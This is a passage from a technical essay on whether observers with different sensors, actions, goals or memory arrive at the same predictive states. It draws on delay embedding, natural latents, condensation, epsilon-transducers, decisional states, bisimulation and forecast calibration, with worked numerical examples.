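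This is about the best case for convergence. Past readings identify the current microstate, which determines every later reading. The theorem also ensures that different microstates lead to different futures, so each observer's causal states match the microstates one to one. The two observers' causal states therefore differ only in their labels.

The word "generic" carries a lot of weight here. It means that almost any small change to an unsuitable sensor would make it suitable, but real sensors can be unsuitable in ways that matter. Lorenz's model of convection has three variables, and its equations are

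dx/dt = σ(y − x), dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − βz,

where σ, ρ and β are constants. Replacing x with −x and y with −y leaves the equations unchanged. The states (x, y, z) and (−x, −y, z) therefore produce the same values of z forever. In the chaotic regime, the trajectory moves between two wings that are mirror images of each other in this sense. An observer who records only z can't tell which wing the system is on, whether they take seven readings or seven million. Their reconstruction has one wing where the full system has two.

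Knowing the wing wouldn't improve any forecast of z, so the z-observer predicts z as well as anyone could and can't tell from the record that anything is missing. An observer who records x can see which wing the system is on. The two observers have different predictive states, even though the system is deterministic and neither sensor is noisy.

Engineers often want a sensor to ignore something, such as the orientation of a part on a conveyor belt. A defender of convergence could call such symmetric sensors rare exceptions, but they are rare among smooth functions picked at random, which is not how engineers choose sensors. A tiny departure from symmetry helps only in principle. A sensor that reads z + 0.01x tells the wings apart, as the theorem requires, but with the usual constants x stays within about 20 of zero, so the added term never exceeds about 0.2. Noise of one unit would hide it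 in any short run of readings.

Noise is also a problem for adequate sensors, because converting readings into a state can magnify errors. Suppose the wheel has radius 1 and each height reading has an error of about 0.01. To find out whether the mark is going up or down, the observer compares two heights. If the wheel makes a quarter turn between readings, the second height gives the missing coordinate with an error of about 0.01. If it turns by only 0.01 radians, the calculation divides the combined error of the two readings, about 0.014, by 0.01. The resulting estimate is off by about 1.4, which makes it useless because the coordinate only ranges from −1 to 1.

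When noise affects the system itself as well as the readings, no finite list determines the microstate exactly, and the theorem no longer applies. Rounding the readings has a similar effect, because a sensor with finitely many possible readings can produce only finitely many lists of length 2d + 1, which can't correspond one to one to a continuum of microstates. Such a sensor has a measurement partition, so we must again ask whether that partition is generating.

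The number of readings can also be impractically large. A litre of air contains roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each with three coordinates of position and three of velocity, so the theorem requires about 3 × 10²³ readings. At a billion readings a second, collecting them would take around ten million years. Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli showed in 1991 that the number depends on the dimension of the region where the system settles, which can be much smaller than that of the whole space. This makes delay embedding practical for a dripping tap or a chemical reaction, but not for observers who want the exact state of a room.

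### A hidden variable that two models must share

People agree about the temperature of a room without knowing where its molecules are. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give an argument for convergence that fits this case better, because it doesn't require anyone to recover a microstate. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different *latent variables*, which are quantities in a model that the agent doesn't observe directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's without knowing Bob's model.

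They use two conditions on a latent Λ:

- *Mediation*: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines Λ, and X₂ alone also determines Λ.

A latent that meets both conditions is *natural*. Temperature is approximately natural for two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature, and someone who knows it learns almost nothing more about one chunk by studying the other.

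The translation theorem assumes that the latents of both agents, Alice and Bob, satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural.

The proof is short in the exact case. If Alice's latent is redundant, she can compute it as either f₁(X₁) or f₂(X₂) and always get the same answer. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of Bob's latent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Two quantities that are independent and always equal must be constant, so each value of Bob's latent goes with a single value of Alice's.

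The converse holds because Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ satisfies mediation trivially, because knowing X₁ leaves no uncertainty about it. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent that Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁. By the same reasoning, it must be a function of X₂, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

### Flipping a coin from a bag

Suppose a bag contains two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10%. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it in two batches, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is the coin's identity. Mediation holds exactly, because the flips are independent once Alice knows the coin. Redundancy holds only approximately, and its error is the uncertainty about the coin that remains after seeing one batch.

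| Flips in each batch | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 |
| 3 | 0.138 |
| 5 | 0.043 |
| 11 | 0.0015 |

Suppose Bob doesn't know there are two kinds of coin and predicts the second batch using only the number of heads in the first. The order of the flips wouldn't improve his prediction, so the count satisfies mediation. With five flips per batch, Bob's count determines Alice's latent to within 0.043 bits. The approximate theorem's bound, which is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, is 0.086 bits here.

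Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and each batch has 1,000 flips. They consider the majority result in the first batch. Unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, the second batch almost always has the same majority, and the average uncertainty is 0.058 bits. The bias satisfies mediation, so the theorem guarantees that it determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The majority is redundant but not natural, because someone told only that most flips were heads still knows little about the bias.

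No finite batch determines a continuous bias exactly. The bias does fit a looser version of the conditions, in which one batch has to contain nearly everything that both batches together reveal about the latent. Whether such a *stochastic* natural latent always has a deterministic counterpart was an open question until August 2026. Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, then gave a computer-checked proof that it does for any two observables with finitely many values, with a total error at most 1,771 times that of the stochastic latent. Other researchers soon reduced the factor to 96 and showed that it can't be lower than 1.948. At 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.001 bits has a deterministic counterpart with an error below 0.1 bits, which is usable but far from tight.

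### When the sensors read different things

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob have the same predictive distribution over the same observables and agree on how to divide these into X₁ and X₂. They can disagree about everything else. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* adds that the two agents may have learned from different sources, provided that their predictions match for some part of the world. But an agent with a camera and an agent with a microphone may have no such part in common, so the theorem assumes away most of the problem that different sensors were supposed to create.

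Redundancy can sometimes let observers with different sensors recover the same state. Suppose Alice's sensor reads chunks 1 and 2 of a gas and Bob's reads chunks 3 and 4. If temperature is a natural latent over all four chunks, it is also a natural latent over any two of them. Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so if Alice models her own chunks correctly, any natural latent she finds there is equivalent to temperature. The same goes for Bob, so they recover the same variable even though they share no observables and have never compared predictions.

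This seems to me the best argument for convergence between different sensors, but it requires more than

 redundancy across the world as a whole. Each sensor has to read at least two parts, and the parts it reads must have nothing else in common. Suppose Alice's thermometer reads too high by some fixed, unknown amount. Both of her readings then include the same error, so the natural latent over her readings is the temperature plus the error. Bob's is the temperature alone, and neither determines the other. Faults like this are common, because everything that passes through one sensor picks up that sensor's quirks.

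If Alice's sensor reads only one part, redundancy helps even less. Suppose each of her readings consists of two fair coin tosses, one of which also appears in Bob's readings. They share exactly one bit, and an observer who saw both records would notice it almost at once. Alice can compute this common variable from her own readings, but nothing in her record distinguishes the shared toss from the private one.

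A little noise can also destroy exact redundancy. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) considers a fair bit that Alice sees perfectly, while Bob's copy has a 1% chance of being replaced by a fresh coin toss. The mutual information between them falls only from 1 bit to 0.955 bits, but the information that both can extract with certainty falls from 1 bit to zero. Either value of Alice's bit can now occur with either value of Bob's, so a function of her bit and a function of his are guaranteed to agree only if both are constant. Consecutive readings of the flipping chain likewise have 0.531 bits of mutual information but no exactly shared variable, and the simplest latent that satisfies mediation contains 0.873 bits.

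Any realistic version of the argument must therefore tolerate errors. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates the minimum size of these errors for two cameras in opposite corners of a room, treating each feed as one number and the pair as jointly Gaussian (following a two-dimensional bell curve). The *remainder* is the information one feed adds about the latent once the other feed is known. If the latent must explain all of the correlation ρ between the feeds, the smallest possible remainder is ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits for each camera.

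| Correlation between feeds | Information shared (bits) | Smallest remainder per camera (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.208 | 0.292 |
| 0.9 | 1.198 | 0.463 |
| 0.99 | 2.826 | 0.496 |
| 0.999 | 4.483 | 0.500 |

Oddly, the remainder grows as the views become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical. Even if the latent may leave some of the correlation unexplained, the best tradeoff between the two kinds of error still leaves about a fifth of a bit of error when the views are very similar. The post concludes that two observers with different views never hold exactly the same concept.

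That is true in this model, but the table also gives fairly good support for convergence. The remainder never exceeds half a bit, while the shared information grows without limit, so observers with similar views disagree about a shrinking fraction of what they know. With a correlation of 0.5, however, the remainder is larger than all the information the feeds share.

Real scenes are not Gaussian, as *Introduction: Gaussian Natural Latents* acknowledges, but the half bit also appears in non-Gaussian cases, such as when Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls of the same biased die. Adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, a gain of half a bit however long the runs are. With the two coins in the bag, by contrast, the error falls towards zero with more flips. Observers can therefore expect to agree more closely about which of a few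 categories something belongs to than about the exact value of a continuous quantity. This may be part of why minds use discrete symbols, according to the source of the camera example.

Two sensors may also have several things in common, and the readings from each sensor may have still more in common with one another. A single latent can't represent all of this. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* allows a separate latent for each group of observables. In the thermometer example, the error could be a latent for Alice's readings only, and the temperature a latent for all four readings. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that agreement between natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's agreement theorem. In a perfect condensation, any single observable determines all the latents that contribute to it. Two perfect condensations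 of the same observables then agree on each latent taken together with the latents for larger groups.

That condition fails for Alice's thermometer, because one reading gives only the sum of the temperature and the error. Under weaker conditions, the states agree less closely. In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) describes two models of a random walk that divide the same stretch of time at different points. Their latents don't match one to one, but a few latents from one model usually determine a latent in the other. Eisenstat leaves open how far this extends, for example to a visual scene where a tree's position and the shape of its branches have overlapping effects on the image.

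Wojciech Zurek's *quantum Darwinism* is a similar account of objectivity from physics. People usually observe an object indirectly, by intercepting a small fragment of its environment, typically some of the light it scatters. The object's interaction with its environment copies certain properties, such as its position, into many separate fragments, while information about other quantum properties doesn't spread this way. Zurek counts a property as objective when many observers can each learn it from their own fragment without disturbing the object. His account goes further than the redundancy condition because the physics of the interaction selects which properties get copied. The observers still have to intercept fragments that contain the record and be able to decode it. Two people looking at a chair from different sides meet these requirements, but a person looking at a sealed bottle and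 a dog sniffing it may not.

### Small disagreements with large effects

Wentworth and Lorell themselves found a serious weakness in the assumption of equal predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. The output equals the input if the channel works and is unrelated noise if it is broken. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, Bob is almost certain that it is broken, and each gives the other possibility a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰.

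Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, since it can be read from either end of the channel. Bob's is empty, because he believes the two ends have nothing in common. Both latents are natural to within about a billionth of a bit. The relative entropy between the two agents' predictions is only about 50 bits, but their latents differ by a million bits. Therefore no theorem can guarantee that agents whose predictions differ slightly in relative entropy have slightly different natural latents.

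Some readers replied that this isn't a defect, because a short experimental report can rightly overturn someone's whole picture of a system. Fifty bits is also a large disagreement by everyday standards, corresponding to odds of about a quadrillion to one, and a single look at both ends of the channel would settle it. This is a good reply for agents who can observe both ends, but agents with different sensors might not be able to. For example, if Bob's sensor reads only the input, nothing he observes will correct him.

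As a partial repair, the post proposes that each agent instead build a latent by *resampling*, or redrawing each observable at random from its distribution given the others. In the channel example, Alice and Bob still disagree about which values this latent is likely to take, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the messages. An addendum from July 2024 proves a general bound of this kind. The bound weakens as the number of observables grows, and the authors call it mediocre.

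Wentworth and Lorell have also worked on a version that uses program lengths instead of probabilities. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) describes a customer and a bartender, both ideal predictors that look for the shortest program that reproduces their data. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and orders "one of those". The puzzle is how both come to mean the same kind of drink. In this version, mediation requires that a nearly shortest description of all the drinks consists of the latent plus separate details for each drink. Redundancy requires that the latent can also be part of a nearly shortest description of each drink on its own. If each agent finds a latent that meets both conditions, a short program converts either latent into the other.

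In this version, a difference between the agents' starting assumptions only adds to the error, so tiny mixtures no longer cause a sudden jump. No computer can find the shortest programs in general, but that matters less for a result about what is possible in principle. The larger limitation is that the customer and the bartender both observe all the same drinks, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification". This version removes the need for equal prior beliefs, but the theorem still wouldn't cover a customer who could see only the colours of the drinks and a bartender who could only taste them.

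## The view that state also depends on actions, purposes and memory

Two observers who receive the same sensor readings may still need different states if they can take different actions, want to predict different things, or can store different amounts of information. For example, a customer and a bartender with identical senses might keep track of different things, because only the bartender can open the bottles.

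### What an agent can do

Barnett and Crutchfield's *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends causal states to systems that take inputs. It describes such a system as a *channel*, a collection of output processes, one for each possible input sequence. The channel's causal states are the states of its *epsilon-transducer*. When the inputs are an agent's actions and the outputs are its observations, two histories share a state if they give the same predictions under every possible sequence of future actions.

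The word "every" makes the available actions part of the definition. Suppose a box contains a coin and has two buttons. "Reset" tosses the coin and displays the result as 1 or 0, while "hold" leaves the coin alone and displays the same result again. Histories that end in 1 and histories that end in 0 give different predictions for "hold", so the agent has two causal states. If the hold button breaks, the coin and display work as before and both kinds of history still occur. But the agent can now only toss the coin again, and the last result doesn't help predict the next toss, so the agent has only one causal state.

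Removing a button in this way can merge the states of the remaining histories but can't split them, because histories that lead to the same predictions for every sequence of actions also do so for the sequences that never use that button. Conversely, adding a button can split states.

Choosing the inputs can also change how many causal states an observer has. Barnett and Crutchfield's *Delay Channel* outputs whatever its input was one step earlier. If a fair coin supplies the inputs, this is the earlier example of a coin and its delayed copy, and someone who watches only the copy has one causal state. An agent who chooses the inputs and sees the same copy has two causal states and can predict every reading.

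Remembering one's own actions also helps with prediction. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a channel that copies its input if the number of 1s since the last 0 in the input is even, and inverts it if that number is odd. Someone who knows only the past inputs, or only the past outputs, may have to look back arbitrarily far to work out which rule applies, but someone who knows both needs only the most recent input and output.

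Watching one agent doesn't reveal the whole channel. Barnett and Crutchfield point out that infinitely many channels can turn the same input process into the same output process. For example, someone who watches an agent that only presses "reset" on the box sees a series of fair coin tosses and learns nothing about what "hold" would do.

### One set of histories, several sets of states

Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, define three kinds of causal state on the same histories of actions and observations:

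- *Environment states* group histories that give the same predictions for observations under every sequence of future actions. These are the states of the epsilon-transducer above.
- *Agent states* group histories that give the same predictions for the agent's actions under every sequence of future observations.
- *Joint states* group histories that give the same predictions for actions and observations together, as the agent and environment actually behave.

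Their example is a noisy version of the box, in which the display shows the wrong side of the coin with a fixed probability below one half, here 0.1. The agent is a simple controller that resets and then holds. If the reading after the hold is 1, it holds once more. Either way, it then starts again with a reset.

In the environment model, the agent might press "hold" any number of times, and each new reading is further evidence about the coin. A reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the coin is a 1 by nine, and a reading of 0 divides them by nine. The environment state is therefore the number of 1s minus the number of 0s since the last reset, counting the reading from the reset itself. This can be any whole number. After one, two and three 1s in a row, the chance that another hold would show a 1 is 0.82, 0.890 and 0.899, and it keeps rising towards 0.9 without reaching it. No two differences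 give the same forecast, so there are infinitely many environment states. (A linear PSR still needs only two core tests, because the coin has only two sides.)

The controller has just three agent states: about to reset, about to hold for the first time, and about to hold again. The joint process has five states:

| What the controller is about to do | Chance that the coin is now 1 | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
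|---|---|---|
| Reset | doesn't matter | 0.5 |
| Hold, after a reset that showed 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Hold, after a reset that showed 0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Hold again, after readings of 1 and 1 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| Hold again, after readings of 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The three sets differ in more than size. Comparing pairs of histories since the last reset shows that the environment states are incomparable with both of the others:

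| First history | Second history | Environment state | Agent state | Joint state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reset 1 | reset 0 | different | same | different |
| reset 1, hold 0 | reset 0, hold 0 | different | same | same |
| reset 0, hold 1 | reset 1, hold 0 | same | different | different |

In the second row, the two histories support different beliefs about the coin, but the controller is about to toss it again, so the joint forecast is the same. In the third row, the evidence about the coin is evenly balanced in both histories, but the controller will hold after one and reset after the other.

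Baltieri and colleagues also define a restricted environment model, which makes ordinary predictions only for actions that the controller might take. Given any other action, the model outputs a failure symbol from then on. For the noisy box, this model has six states, five that correspond to the joint states and one for failure. They prove that the joint states always determine the restricted environment states, apart from the failure state. So if the joint process has finitely many states, the restricted model does too, even when the unrestricted model is infinite.

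The restricted model's states contain information about the controller as well as the box. The two histories in the third row above share an environment state in the full model but not in the restricted one, because "hold" is a permitted question after the first history and a failure after the second. Restricting an agent to its habits can therefore split states as well as merge them, whereas breaking a button can only merge them.

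The number of states also depends on what those habits are. With the same box, display and buttons, a controller that always held exactly m times between resets would have 1 + m(m + 3)/2 joint states, which is 6 for two holds and 66 for ten.

Baltieri and colleagues conclude, for researchers who look for world models inside trained AI systems, that a compact representation learned from recordings of an agent may describe how the agent and environment behaved together, not how the environment would respond to other actions. A model fitted to this controller's behaviour could be exact and still give no forecast of what would happen after a third hold in a row.

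### What an observer wants to know

A full predictive model can be used to answer any question about future readings, but few observers need to answer them all. Soni and Singh (2007), in *Abstraction in Predictive State Representations*, give the example of someone who wants to know which objects are in an image and doesn't care about individual pixels. Their *PSR homomorphisms* turn a predictive state representation (PSR) into a smaller one that can still be used to answer a chosen class of abstract questions exactly.

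The system of two independent bits shows why exact answers are possible. A PSR for readings of both bits needs four core tests, while a PSR for X alone needs two. To predict X, an observer can add up the predictions that differ only in Y, so the chance that X is 0 next is the chance of the reading 00 plus the chance of the reading 01. When a question merges observations, its answers are sums of the detailed predictions, so the number of core tests can fall but can't rise. The number of causal states can rise, as it did for the A/B machine, which had an infinite set of counts.

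Other observers care about forecasts only because they have to make a decision. Brodu (2011), in *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States*, considers someone who has to decide whether to leave equipment outdoors. The payoff depends on both the prediction and what happens:

| | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Predict sun and leave it outside | 1 | −2 |
| Predict rain and keep it inside | −1 | 0 |

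With these payoffs, the owner should leave the equipment outside whenever the chance of rain is below one half. Suppose the weather comes from the A/B machine, with 0 for rain and 1 for sun. The chance of rain after n sunny days is n/(2(n + 1)), which is always below one half. The owner should therefore always leave the equipment outside, and the infinitely many causal states all lead to the same choice. If rain damage costs 5 instead of 2, the threshold drops to 2/7, or about 0.286. The owner should then leave the equipment outside after zero or one sunny days and keep it inside after two or more, so the higher repair cost splits the histories into two groups.

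Brodu calls these groups *iso-prediction states*. His *decisional states* are finer, because two histories belong to the same one only if they have the same best predictions and the same expected payoff. In the equipment example this rule merges nothing, since any change in the chance of rain changes the expected payoff. Decisional states merge forecasts whose differences don't affect the payoffs, such as a forecast of rain and an equally confident forecast of snow, if rain and snow would do the same damage.

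Knowing the best choice today is also not enough to know when to change it. In the version with two groups, the first contains the histories with no sunny days since the last rain and those with one. Another sunny day moves the owner to the second group only if there has already been one, so the owner has to tell the two cases apart. Brodu notes that, in general, transitions between the coarser states can depend on earlier states. Splitting the first group solves the problem here and leaves three states: no sunny days, one, and two or more, as when the count was capped at two. The owner's purpose therefore reduces an infinite set of states to three, one more than the number of choices.

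Brodu also proves that causal states always subdivide decisional states, because two histories with identical forecasts give every choice the same expected payoff. He concludes that no payoff function can require finer distinctions than the causal states make. This supports the view that causal states are objective, because purposes then determine only which causal states an observer may merge.

But the proof assumes that the decision doesn't change the system, and that the payoff depends only on what the states are meant to predict. Brodu states the first assumption, and contrasts the weather with a doctor's decision to give a patient a drug, which changes the patient. The second assumption can fail even when the first holds. Suppose the noisy box has only its reset button, so that its readings are fair coin tosses and there is one causal state. If someone offers a prize for guessing which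 way up the coin is now, an observer whose last reading was 1 should guess 1, and will be right 90% of the time. The observer needs two states to guess this well, although one is enough to predict every later reading. So an observer who cares about something the sensor will never report again can need finer states than the causal states of the readings.

### How rewards change bisimulation classes

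When bisimulation uses rewards as labels, the states it defines depend on the agent's purposes. In the system of two bits, where X flips with probability 0.1 and Y with probability 0.3, suppose an agent sees both bits and receives a reward of 1 in some microstates and 0 in the rest.

| When the reward is 1 | Bisimulation classes |
|---|---|
| Never | {00, 01, 10, 11} |
| X is 1 | {00, 01}, {10, 11} |
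| Y is 1 | {00, 10}, {01, 11} |
| X and Y are equal | {00, 11}, {01, 10} |
| X and Y are both 1 | {00}, {01}, {10}, {11} |

The last goal requires more states than the others, even though it also divides the microstates into only two kinds. The chance of reaching 11 on the next tick is 0.03 from 00, 0.07 from 01, 0.27 from 10 and 0.63 from 11, so the agent must distinguish all four microstates to know its chance of reward.

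If the agent instead loses 1 whenever X is 1, the classes are the same as when it gains 1. Bisimulation depends on whether rewards differ, not on which is higher, so two agents with opposite goals can have identical states.

The modeller must also decide what counts as the same reward. Castro and colleagues require the whole distribution of rewards to match, because features such as the variance may matter. Under this rule, a state that always gives a reward of 1 is not bisimilar to one that gives 0 or 2 with equal probability. This distinction is unnecessary if only the agent's average reward matters.

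### What an observer can store

In *On Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro (2011) notes that sensors are now small and cheap, but that a larger set of observations makes an agent's problem more complex. Castro proposes letting designers specify which observations the agent uses to learn and plan. An agent could then ignore some of what it senses, and two agents with the same hardware could have different states.

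Agents can also forget which observation followed which. Castro and colleagues give essentially this example. From state s, an observer either sees a red light and then hears a bell, or sees a green light and then hears a buzzer, with equal probability. From s′, the buzzer follows the red light and the bell follows the green. The observer can tell s from s′ only if they remember the light when the sound arrives, because each light and each sound on its own has a probability of one half in both states.

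Two definitions of bisimulation for *belief states*, which are probability distributions over the hidden states of a POMDP, give different results in this example. The weak version compares the probabilities of observations and of next classes separately, so it merges s and s′. The strong version also requires the belief states that follow each observation to match, so it keeps s and s′ apart. Castro and colleagues prove that the strong version merges two belief states exactly when they give the same predictions for every sequence of rewards and observations. Bisimulation and prediction therefore agree under partial observability, but only if the definition preserves the link between each observation and what follows it.

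What an observer stores matters even more when the sensor changes. Ho, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Memory*, discuss robots whose cameras can distinguish different things in different conditions. Suppose a robot can tell toy cats from toy dogs by day, but at night can only tell metal from fabric. Earlier evidence has convinced it that a toy is probably a fabric cat. If it stores only its confidence that the toy is a cat, and spreads that confidence evenly over metal and fabric cats, its belief about the material at nightfall will be 50-50 no matter how confident it was. Ho and colleagues therefore have the robot also store how its belief is distributed within each class. Two robots with the same past readings and the same current sensor can hold different beliefs because they summarised the past differently.

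Crutchfield (1994) makes the most general argument of this kind in *The Calculi of Emergence*. He argues that what an observer finds ordered or random depends on how much data, memory and computing time it has, and even more on the class of models it uses. In one example, he models two coupled oscillators whose frequencies are in the golden ratio. At a critical setting, a simple rule can build the record that a two-symbol sensor produces. The rule starts with the strings 1 and 10 and forms each new string by writing the previous one followed by the one before it, which gives 101, 10110, 10110101 and so on.

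Nothing in this record is random, but it never settles into a repeating cycle, so no model with finitely many states can predict it perfectly. An observer who uses only the last few symbols will find some randomness in it:

| Symbols remembered | Apparent randomness (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.959 |
| 1 | 0.593 |
| 2 | 0.367 |
| 4 | 0.226 |
| Unlimited | 0 |

As the observer collects more data and fits larger finite models, the number of states grows without limit. Crutchfield takes such growth as a sign that the observer should switch to a new class of models. In this case, a model with two states and two registers that hold strings describes the record completely. He warns that an observer who doesn't switch will conclude that the system is more random and less complex than it is.

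He makes the same point with the A/B machine. Its infinitely many causal states become a single state if the model includes a counter that goes up by one after each 1 and resets after each 0. But the counter's values correspond one to one with the causal states, and both models give the same forecasts. The new language shortens the description without changing how histories are grouped, so the example is weaker evidence than it may seem that the number of states depends on the observer's modelling language. Limited memory does change the grouping, because an observer who has to stop counting at three treats some histories alike that an observer with unlimited memory would separate.

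Crutchfield calls the detection of structure "inherently subjective, though essential", but he proposes that a pattern is objective if the system itself uses it. His example is market prices, which traders both produce through their behaviour and use to decide what to buy. This criterion needs no outside observer, but it doesn't give the system a single set of states, because a day trader and a pension fund in the same market may rely on different patterns in the prices.

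### Different answers to different questions

A defender of objective states can accept all of these examples. Baltieri and colleagues say that the three kinds of state answer "different predictive questions", and the same reply works for purposes and memory. An owner who pays 2 for rain damage and an owner who pays 5 agree about the weather but use different groupings, which they would swap if they swapped repair bills. Shalizi and Moore's position then still holds, but the observer must specify the available actions, what to predict, the payoffs and the limits on memory, as well as the sensor and the sampling interval.

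Even with so much to specify, the dynamics rule out some groupings of histories. In the equipment example, no payoffs for the next day's weather could make the same choices best after no sunny days and after two, but different choices best after one. The chance of rain is 0 after no sunny days, 1/4 after one and 1/3 after two. Each choice's expected payoff changes linearly with the chance of rain, so a choice that beats another at both 0 and 1/3 also beats it at 1/4.

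The environment states, which are the states of the epsilon-transducer, are a natural starting point. They cover every available action and every future reading, so they contain all the information that an agent with that interface needs to predict its observations. An agent with a narrower question about those observations can merge some of these states. This makes them a better candidate for "the" states than groupings based on a particular payoff or habit. But they are still relative to an interface, and they don't cover payoffs that depend on things the sensor never reports. For an agent with limited memory, even a full specification may not single out one set of states, because several approximate groupings can be equally good.

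The reply also implies that leaving rewards out of the labels isn't always enough to keep an agent's preferences out of its states. An agent's habits usually reflect what it wants, so if the modeller learns the states by watching what the agent does, its goals have helped determine which histories count as different. Using every available action avoids this problem in principle. In practice, someone who has only watched the noisy box's controller has never seen it hold three times in a row, and has to assume that the box would keep behaving as it did for the first two holds.

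## Whether two observers' states can contradict each other

The four views first part ways over what to conclude when observers with different sensors hold different states. Beim Graben and Atmanspacher call most such descriptions incompatible, while Shalizi and Moore treat them as answers to different questions. Part of the dispute disappears once we separate three claims:

- *The states differ.* In the system of two independent bits, the joint observer has four states and the X-observer has two, but anyone who knows the joint state can work out the X-observer's.
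- *Neither observer can compute the other's state.* This is true of the X-observer and the Y-observer.
- *The states contradict each other.* Both observers forecast the same event, and their forecasts can't both be right.

A causal state predicts only its own observer's readings, so the X-observer's and Y-observer's states cannot contradict each other on their own. The observers can contradict each other only if both make predictions about the same event, which requires each to have a model that connects its readings to that event.

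We count an observer as right if it is *calibrated*, meaning that among all the occasions when it has a given history, the event happens as often as it forecasts. The more common test groups occasions by forecast instead of by history. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Refinement as a Service*, point out that this test is weaker, because a forecaster can pass it by forecasting 1/2 in two situations where the true chances are 0 and 1.

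### Averages of sharper forecasts

In the delayed-copy example, the Y-observer always gives the next Y a 1/2 chance of being 1, while an observer who sees the current X gives it a chance of 0 or 1 and is never wrong. Over a thousand ticks, about 500 of the Y values will be 1, so the Y-observer is also calibrated, although it can't tell in advance which values those will be.

The same reasoning covers any two observers of one classical process. If their histories are a and b, then

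P(event | a) = Σ P(b | a) · P(event | a, b), summed over every possible b.

The last factor is the joint observer's forecast, so the first observer's forecast is an average of the joint observer's forecasts, weighted by how likely each b is given a. The second observer's forecast is also an average of the joint forecasts, but with different weights. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (Garg, Kim and Reingold, 2019) uses this property to define when one calibrated predictor refines another. Whenever the coarser predictor gives a probability v, the finer predictor's forecasts must average v.

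Neither observer has to be better informed than the other. In the two-bit system, where X flips with probability 0.1 and Y with probability 0.3, suppose each observer forecasts whether X and Y will both be 1 at the next tick.

| Current microstate | X-observer's forecast | Y-observer's forecast | Joint observer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 01 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
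| 10 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 11 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.63 |

Two calibrated observers can assign different probabilities in the same microstate without contradicting each other, because each averages over the microstates it cannot tell apart. In microstate 10, both observers are calibrated, but one assigns 0.45, the average of 0.27 and 0.63, and the other assigns 0.15, the average of 0.03 and 0.27.

Leifer and Spekkens (2011), in *A Bayesian approach to compatibility, improvement, and pooling of quantum states*, prove that two probability distributions can result from conditioning one joint distribution on different evidence if and only if some outcome has a positive probability under both. Two observers can therefore give the same event probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 without contradicting each other, but not probabilities of 1 and 0.

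Extreme disagreements must still be rare. Suppose two observers are both calibrated, and one gives an event a probability of at least 0.999 while the other gives it at most 0.001. Whatever happens, one of them is wrong, and each is wrong in at most one in a thousand of its forecasts this confident, so they can disagree this strongly on at most two occasions in a thousand. If they do so more often, at least one of their models is miscalibrated.

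This favours Shalizi and Moore. The averaging argument requires only a joint distribution, and any two classical sensors on one system have one, however little their readings overlap. The argument therefore applies even to the sensors that beim Graben and Atmanspacher call complementary.

### When a forecaster is wrong

Real observers can contradict each other because their models can be false. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, describe an agent that watches its environment without acting on it and interprets what it sees through a fixed, possibly misleading internal model. If the Y-observer's model wrongly gives the coin a 90% chance of landing 1, the observer will forecast 0.9 for every Y. It can detect the mistake from its own record, since only half the readings are 1s.

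*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) seems to rule out lasting disagreement about individual probabilities between two parties who agree on the data. It shows that if their models differ substantially, the models themselves can be used to falsify and improve at least one of them. The procedure, as described in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025), finds a group of cases on which the models disagree, then corrects one model so that it is right on average for that group. It repeats this until the two models nearly agree, and no correction makes a model less accurate.

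The X-observer and the Y-observer can disagree forever while both stay calibrated, and this is consistent with the theorem. When one gives a probability of 0.45 that both bits will be 1 at the next tick and the other gives 0.15, the actual frequency is 27%. Both forecasts are therefore wrong for this group of ticks, although each is right on average over all the ticks when its observer has that reading. Only someone with both sets of readings can identify the group, so the theorem applies once the observers share their data. Until then, neither has made a mistake, and their disagreement shows that they have something to learn from each other.

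### Which sensor is more useful

Even if two observers never contradict each other, one may be better informed, and comparing their states is a poor way to tell which. In the A/B machine, neither observer's state determines the other's. But the observer who also sees the hidden state could produce the other's whole record by deleting part of its own, so it can't be the less informed of the two.

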